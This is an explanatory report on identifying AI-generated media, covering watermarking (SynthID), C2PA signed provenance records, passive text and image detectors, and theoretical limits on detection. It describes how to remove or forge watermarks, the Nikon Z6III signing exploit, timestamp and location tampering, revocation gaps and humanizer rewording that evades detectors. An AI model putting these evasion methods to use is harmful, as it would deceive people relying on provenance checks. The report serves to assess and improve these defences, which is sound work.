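The proof relies on the detector's low false positive rate. If the detector flags only 1 in 1,000 of all good outputs, it will also flag the attacker's output only about 1 time in 1,000 after enough random changes. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed three text watermarks, including the green lists of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and image watermarks including Stable Signature, with only a slight loss of quality. They expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, because better models can also assess quality more accurately.

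The theorem applies to removing watermarks, not forging them. It does not rule out a watermark that survives compression, cropping and other everyday edits, or one that takes substantial resources to remove. It also defines quality by how well an output answers the prompt. An attacker who needs one particular picture almost unchanged has fewer acceptable alternatives than someone who would accept any good picture of a red stop sign.

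The companies that use watermarks largely accept this limit. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, and that they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. They aim to stop people without access to the system's internals from removing marks on a large scale. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) similarly argues that no single technique is enough. These replies are reasonable if the purpose is to label the output of ordinary users, but they offer little to someone who has to judge a picture from a skilled and motivated adversary.

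### Removal and forgery

Researchers without the key have removed several kinds of image watermarks and, in some cases, made unmarked images pass as marked ones. Tree-Ring is particularly vulnerable because its pattern is regular and a neural network can learn it from examples.

Forging a watermark is arguably more dangerous than removing one, because a forged watermark creates false evidence that someone could use to discredit a genuine photograph. Removal only takes away evidence, since a missing watermark proves little. Robustness makes forgery worse in one respect, because a mark that tolerates small edits also remains after an edit that changes what the picture shows. Fritz therefore suggests a strict version of the mark for secure verification and a more tolerant one for general detection.

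Google has tried to make SynthID's pattern depend on the picture, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues describe a second safeguard, in which the provider stores a compact description of every picture it generates. A picture then counts as genuine output only if it carries the right payload and resembles a stored description. Such a database is costly to maintain, and false matches become more common as it grows.

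Publishing the encoder or the detector helps attackers, since they can then test their attempts as often as they like. Fritz would still prefer methods that stay secure when everyone knows how they work, and finds no clear winner among existing methods. In October 2025, Fritz complained that Google had released too little information to assess SynthID. Gowal and colleagues' paper, published the same month, provides much of the missing information for images, but not for video.

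### SynthID at OpenAI

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. These images also carry signed metadata, which records more about a file's origin but is easily lost. A screenshot discards the metadata but may keep the watermark. Fritz also recommends combining watermarks with signed metadata. On 31 July, OpenAI extended SynthID to audio.

OpenAI also runs a public checker for images and audio. *Content provenance*, its guide for developers, explains that the checker reports the watermark and the metadata separately. In the guide's sample result for an image, the checker finds the metadata but not the watermark. The checker recognises only OpenAI's own output, and it can miss even that if the file comes from an older model or has been altered. OpenAI tells users not to treat a negative result as proof that a person made the content,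 and not to infer the prompt, the account or the creator from a positive one. Coverage varies by product, model, file type and date, according to an OpenAI help page.

### The SynthID Detector

Google at first opened its own checker, the SynthID Detector, only to selected testers. In May 2025, it invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list (Google, *SynthID Detector*). Google opened the site to everyone on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. By then the company had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*.

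Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* names Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, as sources whose content the SynthID detector can recognise, with Apple to follow soon. ElevenLabs, which generates speech, is not on the list, although PPC Land reports that Google named it as an adopter in May. Meta's Muse Image uses a different watermark, so Google's detector can't recognise its pictures. A platform would have to run both companies' detectors to recognise both watermarks.

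The site returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also indicates which segments carry the mark. Google explains that a file with a negative result may come from a model without SynthID, may have been created before its maker adopted the watermark, or may have been edited so heavily that the signal weakened (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Constantin reports that people can also strip the watermark in some cases. Google advises people to upload the best available copy and look for other evidence before they decide.

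False alarms can also happen, though Google calls them very rare. It has not published error rates for the site, and the 0.1% in Gowal and colleagues' tests was a setting they chose for comparing schemes. The rate matters because Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a million unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

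Users of the site have to sign in, and Google limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking. These restrictions make it harder for attackers to test altered pictures against the detector, but they also stop newsrooms and researchers from screening large collections.

A positive result does not show whether a model generated the picture or someone used the model to edit a photograph. Google's sample result describes the media only as "made or edited with Google AI" and includes a warning that the file may have changed since. A real photograph of a stop sign would therefore get a positive result if its owner had used Gemini to remove a passer-by, while the image of a red stop sign from FLUX.1 would normally get a negative one.

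## Attaching a signed history to a file

A watermark has room for only a short message, but metadata stored in a picture's file can hold a full account of how the picture was made and edited. Ordinary metadata is easy to change, so a record that strangers can rely on needs a digital signature. The main standard for such records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the coalition to Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and to Project Origin, which the BBC and Microsoft ran.

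### What the record contains

Each record in the C2PA specification is a manifest, which consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are statements about the file, for example that a certain program created it at a certain time. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signature covers the claim.

A hash is a number that a program computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, one of the three functions C2PA allows, gives a number of 256 bits. Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If H is the hash function and A₀ is the assertion that ties the record to the picture, then

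A₀ = H(bytes of the file outside the record)

C = (H(A₀), H(A₁), …, H(A_n), name of the signing program)

S = Sign(k, C)

Here A₁ to A_n are the other assertions, C is the claim, and k is the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature S, but only someone with k can produce it.

Suppose a forger changes a stop sign in a signed picture from red to white. The file then no longer matches the hash in A₀. If the forger replaces that hash, A₀ no longer matches the claim. If the forger also updates the claim, the signature fails, and making a new one requires the signing key k.

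The record usually sits inside the file it describes, so the hash can't cover the record's own bytes. The program reserves space for the record, hashes the rest of the file, and then writes the record into that space. It may also leave other parts of the file out of the hash.

The public key comes in a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key. Another authority may vouch for the first, and a verifier follows this chain until it reaches an authority on its trust list. C2PA's default trust list is for hardware and software, so the signature on a photograph normally comes from the camera or program, not the photographer. The claim separates assertions the signer vouches for from those it only collected, such as a name the user typed in. A companion specification, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation add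 a separate signature.

A signed record stops being valid when its certificate expires unless it has a timestamp, so the signing program should also request one. An independent timestamp authority signs the signature together with the current time, which proves that the signature existed by then and lets a verifier accept the record after the certificate expires.

### From generator to publisher

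Suppose a commercial generator makes a picture of a red stop sign, a designer brightens it in a photo editor, and a news site adds a caption and publishes it. The table follows the specification and the worked examples in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026).

| Signer | Actions recorded | Earlier version | Content hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | "Created", with the time, the program and a code for AI-generated media | None | Hash of the original picture |
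| Photo editor | "Opened" and "edited", with a code for human edits | The generator's record | Hash of the brightened picture |
| Publisher | "Edited metadata" and "published" | The editor's record | None, because the picture has not changed |

The generator can also record the model's name, the prompt, any reference images and the generation settings. If the settings include the seed, someone who has the model could use the record to rerun the generation and study how the model computed the picture. This is one of the few cases where a mark helps to explain an output, though providers don't have to include any of these details.

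When the editor opens the picture, it must check the generator's record and save the result of the check. It keeps that record in the file and adds its own, which contains a hash of the earlier one. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends signing at significant moments, such as when the user exports the picture. The editor doesn't have to sign after every change.

The publisher can remove an earlier assertion, such as where a photograph was taken, but it has to declare the removal. It can't remove the list of actions or the content hash. If it shrinks the photograph to fit the page, it needs a full record with a new hash.

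A verifier starts with the latest record. It recomputes the hash of every assertion, checks the signature with the public key, and follows the certificate to the trust list. It also checks that the certificate was valid at the time of signing and may check whether the issuer has revoked it. Then it hashes the picture and compares that hash with the editor's, since the publisher added none. It can't recompute the generator's hash because the original pixels are gone, so for that step it relies on the result the editor saved.

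C2PA calls a record "valid" if the signature and dates are in order, and "trusted" if the certificate also traces back to one on the trust list. The difference matters because anyone can create a key and sign with it.

### What a valid signature proves

A trusted record proves that the holder of a particular key signed its statements, and that the statements and the hashed part of the file have not changed since. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that this does not prove that the content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A camera pointed at a screen can sign an accurate record of taking a photograph, even if the screen shows a generated picture.

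A record can also be accurate but incomplete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that an attacker can also strip a record and attach a new one with different assertions. The new record may pass every mathematical check, so a reader has to look at who signed it.

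An examiner can conclude little from a missing record or a missing watermark. But a conflict between the two marks is a concrete reason to investigate, such as when a file has a generator's watermark but its signed history lists only a camera and human edits.

### Marking synthetic files or signing originals

Generators can attach a record to warn people that a picture is synthetic, and cameras can use the same format to support a photographer's statement that a picture is not synthetic.

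The main argument for marking synthetic files is that a few companies run the most popular generators, so if they sign every output, they cover a huge number of pictures without any effort from users. But someone who wants to deceive people can delete the signed record in seconds, or use an open-weight model that never adds one.

The incentives are better for camera originals. A photographer who wants people to believe a picture has a reason to keep its record, and a forger has to obtain a trusted signature rather than just delete one. Kodera (2026), writing for ITmedia, sees C2PA's role shifting in this direction as generated video becomes indistinguishable from real footage, and discusses the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster with wartime disinformation. Institutions can sign their own material for the same reason. The UK government is trying this with some of its content, according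 to Government Communications' *Content Credentials* (October 2026).

But most genuine photographs have no signature. If people came to expect one, they might dismiss real evidence from someone who has an old phone or who removed the record for safety. Signing originals can therefore support a genuine picture but can't expose a fake one. Marking synthetic files is still useful for that, although a missing mark doesn't show that a picture is genuine.

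A camera's signature is trustworthy only to the extent that the camera controls what gets signed. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes signing inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the device's other software can't interfere with. The record would then include evidence that certified firmware signed the picture.

### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with firmware version 2.00. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (September 2025) reported that a user, Adam Horshack, had found a way to misuse it. Horshack had two of these cameras, only one of which had signing turned on. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". He then moved the memory card to the signing camera and used its multiple exposure mode, which can take an existing raw file as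 the first exposure. The camera signed the combined picture as one it had taken.

Nikon suspended its authenticity service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack then made an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, converted it to Nikon's raw format, and got it signed in the same way. The result was an exact digital copy of the picture, not a photograph of a screen. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) adds that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates.

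The camera's software let a picture from elsewhere into a signing process meant only for images captured by the sensor. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography.

Nikon then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*). This did not solve the problem either, because revocation only works if verifiers check for it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the forged pictures. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation of the camera's certificate to November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checker still rated the signature on one of the AI images as valid and a second certified checker rated it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

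### Weak points in the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues studied versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and products that use it. They argue that the specification's rules partly caused the inconsistent results in the Nikon case. C2PA lets a verifier skip the online check for revocation, and it bans downloadable lists of revoked certificates on the grounds that they can be large and slow to download. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the check is essential and that lists protect privacy better than asking an issuer about one certificate at a time.

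They also found that an attacker can replace a timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Checkers displayed the altered date without a warning. In a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, the location was in a part of the file that the hash did not cover. The researchers changed the location, and a certified checker displayed the false one without detecting the change. C2PA allows the hash to leave out parts of a file so that people can remove private details later. Under its specification, the signer is responsible for a location only if it appears in a signed assertion that the signer vouches for. Few people who see a location next to a "valid" result will know whether the signer vouched for it.

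Some records have failed verification without any attack. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although the file was the same.

The timestamp and location attacks leave the picture itself protected. Poor revocation checks are more serious because they let someone with a compromised key sign any picture. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 include some of the changes the researchers suggested, but the researchers say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. This is sound advice for anyone who would treat a positive result as conclusive, but an examiner can still use a record as a lead and confirm it by other means.

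### Who signs now

Leica's M11-P, from October 2023, was the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Adobe includes them in Creative Cloud, and several image generators attach them to their outputs. OpenAI joined the coalition's steering committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*), and Sora launched with both a visible watermark and a signed record on its videos (Axios, *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can*, 2025). TikTok joined the committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

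C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. This figure does not measure what share of new pictures have a record, or how many of those records reach a reader. Version 2.3 of the standard also covers live video and plain text, where the record is written in invisible characters.

### How platforms treat the record

Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record, and some ways of saving a file can too. The Decoder found that the download button on Sora's site kept a video's record, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it.

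A platform can read the record during upload, label the post, and then delete the record, so labelling and record-keeping have to be checked separately. The Washington Post tested both in late 2025 by uploading an AI-generated video to eight large platforms (the AI Incident Database reproduces its findings). Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see the notice. All eight platforms removed the record, so nobody who downloaded the video from them could inspect its history. The test used only one clip, but the result suggests that removal was normal practice.

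Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, measured labelling on a larger scale in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. The figure depends on which generators Indicator chose, so it is not an estimate for all AI content on these sites.

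Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026. According to a summary by IPTC, a standards body for the news media, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube now labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models. But some images from Meta AI got a label on Meta's own Instagram and not on other platforms. The failures depend on the combination of generator and platform, which an average rate doesn't show. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that consistent labels require coordination that platforms seem unwilling or unable to take on.

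Labels also don't always come from a signed record. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* explains that the company adds its "AI Info" label when it detects industry-standard AI indicators or when the uploader discloses that AI was used. A reader who sees only the label can't tell why it was added or check the evidence behind it.

Records of genuine footage can be just as hard to find. In 2024, YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" label for videos uploaded with a suitable record. According to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024), the label appears in the expanded description, so someone who only watches the video won't see it.

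### Recovering a lost record

A signer can prepare for the loss of a record by storing a copy in an online repository. The picture then needs something that survives an upload and leads back to the copy. C2PA allows either an invisible watermark containing an identifier or a fingerprint, which is a compact description that a program computes from the picture's appearance. C2PA (2024) described a browser that would detect the watermark and fetch the missing record from the cloud.

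The recovered record is weaker evidence than one that never left the file. Its signature can still be valid, but the content hash won't match, because the platform has re-encoded the picture. The recovery shows only that a signed record exists for a very similar picture. Someone then has to compare the picture with the thumbnail in the record, if there is one, and might miss a small change. C2PA therefore forbids using a watermark or fingerprint in place of the content hash.

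Fingerprints can also match by accident. If a repository holds a billion records, and two unrelated pictures have a 1 in 100 million chance of matching, a search returns about 10 wrong records on average. Attackers can also cause false matches deliberately. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes earlier research in which specially made content matched the fingerprint or watermark of a legitimate file and so acquired that file's history.

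Recovery also creates a privacy risk, because removing the metadata no longer separates a file from its history. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from a report by the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it to journalists anonymously. She has not used AI, but her distributors require C2PA-enabled software, which asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If those details enter the record, the footage could identify her. She could delete the record before sending the file, but if the software had also added a watermark and stored a copy of the record in an online repository, anyone able to search the repository might still find her name.

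C2PA encourages developers to let creators decide which details to include, but this helps only if creators know what the software records before they export their footage. A camera that signs with its own key raises a similar privacy problem even if the signed data includes no name, because anyone who has two of its signed pictures can tell that they came from the same device.

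## Judging media that carry no mark

The red stop sign from FLUX.1 could easily reach a reader without a watermark or a signed record. Passive detection is the attempt to recognise such items from their content alone, using unintended traces of generation. These traces can disappear when a developer changes the model or someone edits the file.

### Word probabilities

A language model writes by drawing from its own probabilities, so its text tends to be predictable to other language models as well, which means it has low perplexity. Human writing usually has higher perplexity.

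An unusual prompt can hide this trace. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt the combination is surprising, and the answer's perplexity was well above the average even for human text. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by comparing two closely related models:

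B = [−Σ_i log p₁(x_i)] / [−Σ_i Σ_v p₁(v) log p₂(v)]

Here x_i is the i-th token, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give at that position, and v runs over the vocabulary. The top line measures how surprising the actual words are. The bottom line measures how surprising one model's predictions are under the other, which is high for a strange subject whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The capybara text averaged 2.20 per token on the top line, and its score of 0.73 implies about 3.0 on the bottom. Binoculars flags any text that scores below 0.901.

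In 2024 Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on any examples. More recent results are much worse. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Binoculars and three other public detectors on 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, rewritten by 23 model versions. At a false positive rate of 1%, all four detectors missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites. This may be partly because the rewrites keep the scientists' terms and findings. Researchers still use Binoculars for comparison, and *SPADE* (2026) runs it with newer model pairs from the Llama and Qwen families.

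Some people also write predictably, especially in a second language. In a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, discussed in Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026), seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. But Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test, found no disadvantage for non-native writers.

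### Trained text classifiers

Pangram, a commercial detector that many recent studies use, is a neural network that learned from examples, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. It does not rely on perplexity. Its makers repeatedly look for human texts that it misclassifies and train it on those too. Pangram scores a text segment by segment and then gives an overall label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

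Several tests have measured Pangram's errors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used texts in six genres, from novels to restaurant reviews. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used web pages from a control period. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) combined 24 existing collections. The tests in the table did not all use the same version.

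| Test | Human texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | AI text detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0 to 0.75%, depending on genre | 98 to 100%, depending on genre and model |
| Epoch AI | 495 | None | 100% with a basic prompt, 90% when imitating an author |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 1 | A minority of rewrites by one new model |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 | 2 | 70.8% of non-English text |
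| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | None | 97% |

A detector with a true error rate of about 3 in 10,000 could still make no errors on 9,687 texts. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram, so that test is not fully independent. Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre using the same texts they then tested, which overstates the accuracy of every detector in their study. But in all of these tests, Pangram rarely flagged human writing in English.

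This is not true of all detectors. Originality.ai, another commercial product, wrongly flagged 4% of Epoch AI's human passages and 10% of the fiction. An older open-source detector that Jabarian and Imas tested flagged between 31% and 78% of human text. Even good detectors can disagree. In the study of American newspapers, the rival product GPTZero contradicted Pangram on 118 of 1,000 articles. Pangram labelled 108 of these as AI and GPTZero labelled them as human.

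A label of "mixed" is weaker evidence than a label of "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors had very low false positive rates for the "AI" label. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI, and GPTZero's rose tenfold when the researchers both counted "mixed" as AI and relaxed the confidence threshold. Mixed text also has no agreed definition. Some of the collections Desai and colleagues used count a text as AI prose after a model has changed 2% of its words, while Pangram requires more editing than that.

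General-purpose language models can now detect AI-generated text too. Desai and colleagues gave them one text at a time with a simple prompt and no web access. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written texts. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as good and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

These models also give reasons, which can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date before 2022. When it used this argument about texts in which a model had written up a person's ideas, its accuracy in identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

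### New models, imitation and rewording

Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors to test how well they catch text rewritten by a new model. Detectors trained on a version's own rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of them. Detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family. Detectors can also fail on older models. Those trained on versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4.

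Much of the trace probably lies in vocabulary. The more two versions differed in their word frequencies, the worse a detector for one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85).

Training on every version does not solve the problem. If a journal ran all 23 detectors and flagged an abstract whenever any of them did, it would wrongly flag 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. With their thresholds raised together to produce about as few false alarms as the single detector, the 23 detectors still missed one in six of those rewrites.

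Asking a model to imitate someone also helps its text avoid detection. Epoch AI gave three models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Results conflict on how well detectors catch AI text that has been reworded by "humanizers", programs meant to make it look human. Jabarian and Imas found that one called StealthGPT had little effect on Pangram. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram's high scores for AI-rewritten academic text largely disappeared after humanizing. According to *one pager brief on pangram labs* (2026), whose figures seem to come from the company itself, Binoculars caught 29.7% of humanized text, an ordinary version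 of Pangram caught 73.1%, and a version trained for humanizers caught 93.7%. The outcome evidently depends on whether the detector was trained on similar rewording, so a negative result means little if the writer had a reason to hide that a model was involved.

### Pixel patterns

Research on the architecture of image generators explains why they leave a different kind of trace. The decoder has to turn a small grid into a large picture. One way to double the length of a row of values is to put a zero after each value and then smooth the result. With the zeros added, the row 5, 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0. A filter that adds half of each neighbour to every value then gives 5 everywhere. But the network learns its filters from data, and they are rarely exact. If the filter adds 0.45 of each neighbour instead, the row alternates between 5 and 4.5.

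A viewer would not notice a much fainter version of this pattern, but a Fourier transform shows it as a peak at a wavelength of two pixels. In general, inserting zeros copies the row's spectrum to higher frequencies:

Y(f) = X(2f)

X is the spectrum of the original row, and Y is the spectrum of the longer row. X repeats with a period of 1. The smoothing filter should remove the extra copy of the spectrum, and any part that remains is the trace. Zhang, Karaman and Chang gave this explanation in 2019 for GANs, an older type of image generator. Decoders that duplicate values instead of inserting zeros can leave related patterns between neighbouring pixels.

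Resizing and compression weaken such patterns, because both discard fine detail. A detector may also learn the wrong trace. In 2024, Grommelt and colleagues found that the photographs in a popular training collection differed from the generated pictures in compression and size, and that detectors had learned these differences. Removing them improved two detectors' performance on unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points.

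### Reconstruction

Another method asks how well a known generator can reproduce the picture. Besides the decoder D, models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion come with an encoder E, which compresses a picture into a grid. The examiner passes the picture x through both and measures the difference d:

error(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

A picture that came from this decoder is one it can produce, so the error in reproducing it tends to be small. A photograph contains details that the decoder cannot reproduce as well. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer used this difference in their 2024 method AEROBLADE, which needs no training. It separated photographs from pictures made by several generators with an average precision of 0.992, where 1 is perfect.

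A related method, DIRE, also runs the denoising network backwards and then forwards again. Both methods need the generator that made the image or a closely related one. A photograph with little detail, such as one of a clear sky, may be easy to reconstruct too. Anyone can also pass a genuine photograph through the encoder and decoder, which would give it much the same trace as a generated picture.

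### Pictures, video and sound from the wild

Detectors of images, video and audio do far worse on material that people actually share. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. A common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item, so guessing gives 0.5. For each medium, the table shows the open-source detector with the highest AUROC on the 2024 material and the best accuracy of any commercial product.

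| Medium | Open-source AUROC, original tests | Open-source AUROC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 82% |

The score of the detector based on neighbouring pixels fell from 0.98 to 0.53, and that of the detector based on reconstruction fell from 0.99 to 0.52. The best commercial image detector was right about 99% of the images it flagged as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

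These items were harder than average because people had already found them difficult to judge. The researchers also kept only images and videos with photorealistic faces, so the figures may not apply to those without such faces, such as street scenes. Analysts labelled the items using original sources and visible flaws, and disagreed on fewer than 10% of those they checked twice. Chandra and colleagues infer from this that detectors should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy. The audio result is probably too favourable, because the analysts sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide the label.

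Training the open-source detectors on part of the new collection raised the best accuracy to 75% for video and 86% for audio, but helped little with images. The remaining errors have some clear causes. Background music lowered audio accuracy by about 18%, and text on an image lowered image accuracy by 9%. Video detectors did worse when only some of the faces in a scene were fake, because most are built on the assumption that the whole video is either real or manipulated.

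More recent work supports this. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents a new detector, cites a collection of deceptive images on which leading detectors do little better than chance. In another test, simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors. Fritz adds that a detector can fail just because new fakes have a higher resolution than its training examples.

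### What people can tell unaided

Most people cannot reliably recognise synthetic media. Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) tested 3,002 people in Germany, China and the United States on images, audio and text, and most participants were effectively guessing. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers by Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 55.5%, not clearly better than chance. In a 2025 Microsoft study, more than 12,500 people judged individual images correctly 62% of the time. These studies used generators that are now old, and the output of newer ones is unlikely to be easier to recognise.

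Practice makes people much better at recognizing AI-generated text. In 2025, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked five people who often used language models for writing to judge whether 300 articles were written by humans or AI. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to sound more human.

### Is there a limit to detection?

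Better detectors can only use differences that exist. Let h(s) be the probability that a person writes the text s, and m(s) the probability that a model does. The total variation distance between the two is

TV = ½ Σ_s |h(s) − m(s)|

It is 0 if people and models write every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this distance to limit what any detector can achieve. At every threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, so adding up this limit over all false positive rates F gives

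AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(F + TV, 1) dF = ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.68. Catching 90% of AI text at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better models, or a program that paraphrases their output, would bring the two distributions closer. In their experiments, paraphrasing cut the AUROC of DetectGPT, a detector based on word probabilities, from 0.965 to 0.598.

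Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an examiner often has more than one text. For n independent texts from the same source, the distance grows towards 1:

TV_n = 1 − exp(−n I + o(n))

where I depends on how different the two distributions are, and o(n) stands for terms that matter less and less as n grows. Suppose the only difference is that a model uses a certain phrase in 60% of its posts and people use it in 40% of theirs. For one post TV is 0.2, and even the best detector is wrong 40% of the time if both sources are equally likely. With 25 posts from one account, TV is about 0.69 and the error rate falls to 15%. With 101 posts, it is about 2%. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance means collecting about four times as many.

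Both results are correct, as Schnell points out, but they make different assumptions about what the examiner has. The reply helps a platform that suspects an account of being a bot much more than it helps a teacher with a single essay. A longer essay also contains more evidence, although its sentences are not independent. Both results treat human writing as one distribution, but novelists, schoolchildren and scientists writing in a second language write very differently, so a large distance between human and machine text in one genre is little evidence of a large distance in another.

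The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV. If Pangram catches 97% of AI text and flags almost no human text, TV must be at least about 0.97 for the collections that Desai and colleagues used. The ordinary output of current models has therefore not converged with human text as predicted. The theory still allows convergence when someone deliberately makes a model imitate a person, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that such imitation already works some of the time.

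### Naming the generator

Some traces are specific enough to identify the model. Desai and colleagues asked language models which company's model had written a story, news article or opinion piece. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from eight other companies. They usually attributed texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models to GPT, perhaps because Moonshot and Alibaba trained their models on the output of Claude and GPT. A text's resemblance to Claude's writing is therefore weak evidence that Claude wrote it if a model trained on Claude's output could have written it.

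The same kind of prompt can identify human authors. Without a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 conference, none of which had ever been public. But models rarely identify people whose writing they have not seen in training.

For pictures, an examiner can collect many outputs of one generator and average what is left after removing the visible content:

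K = (1/N) Σ_i (x_i − denoise(x_i))

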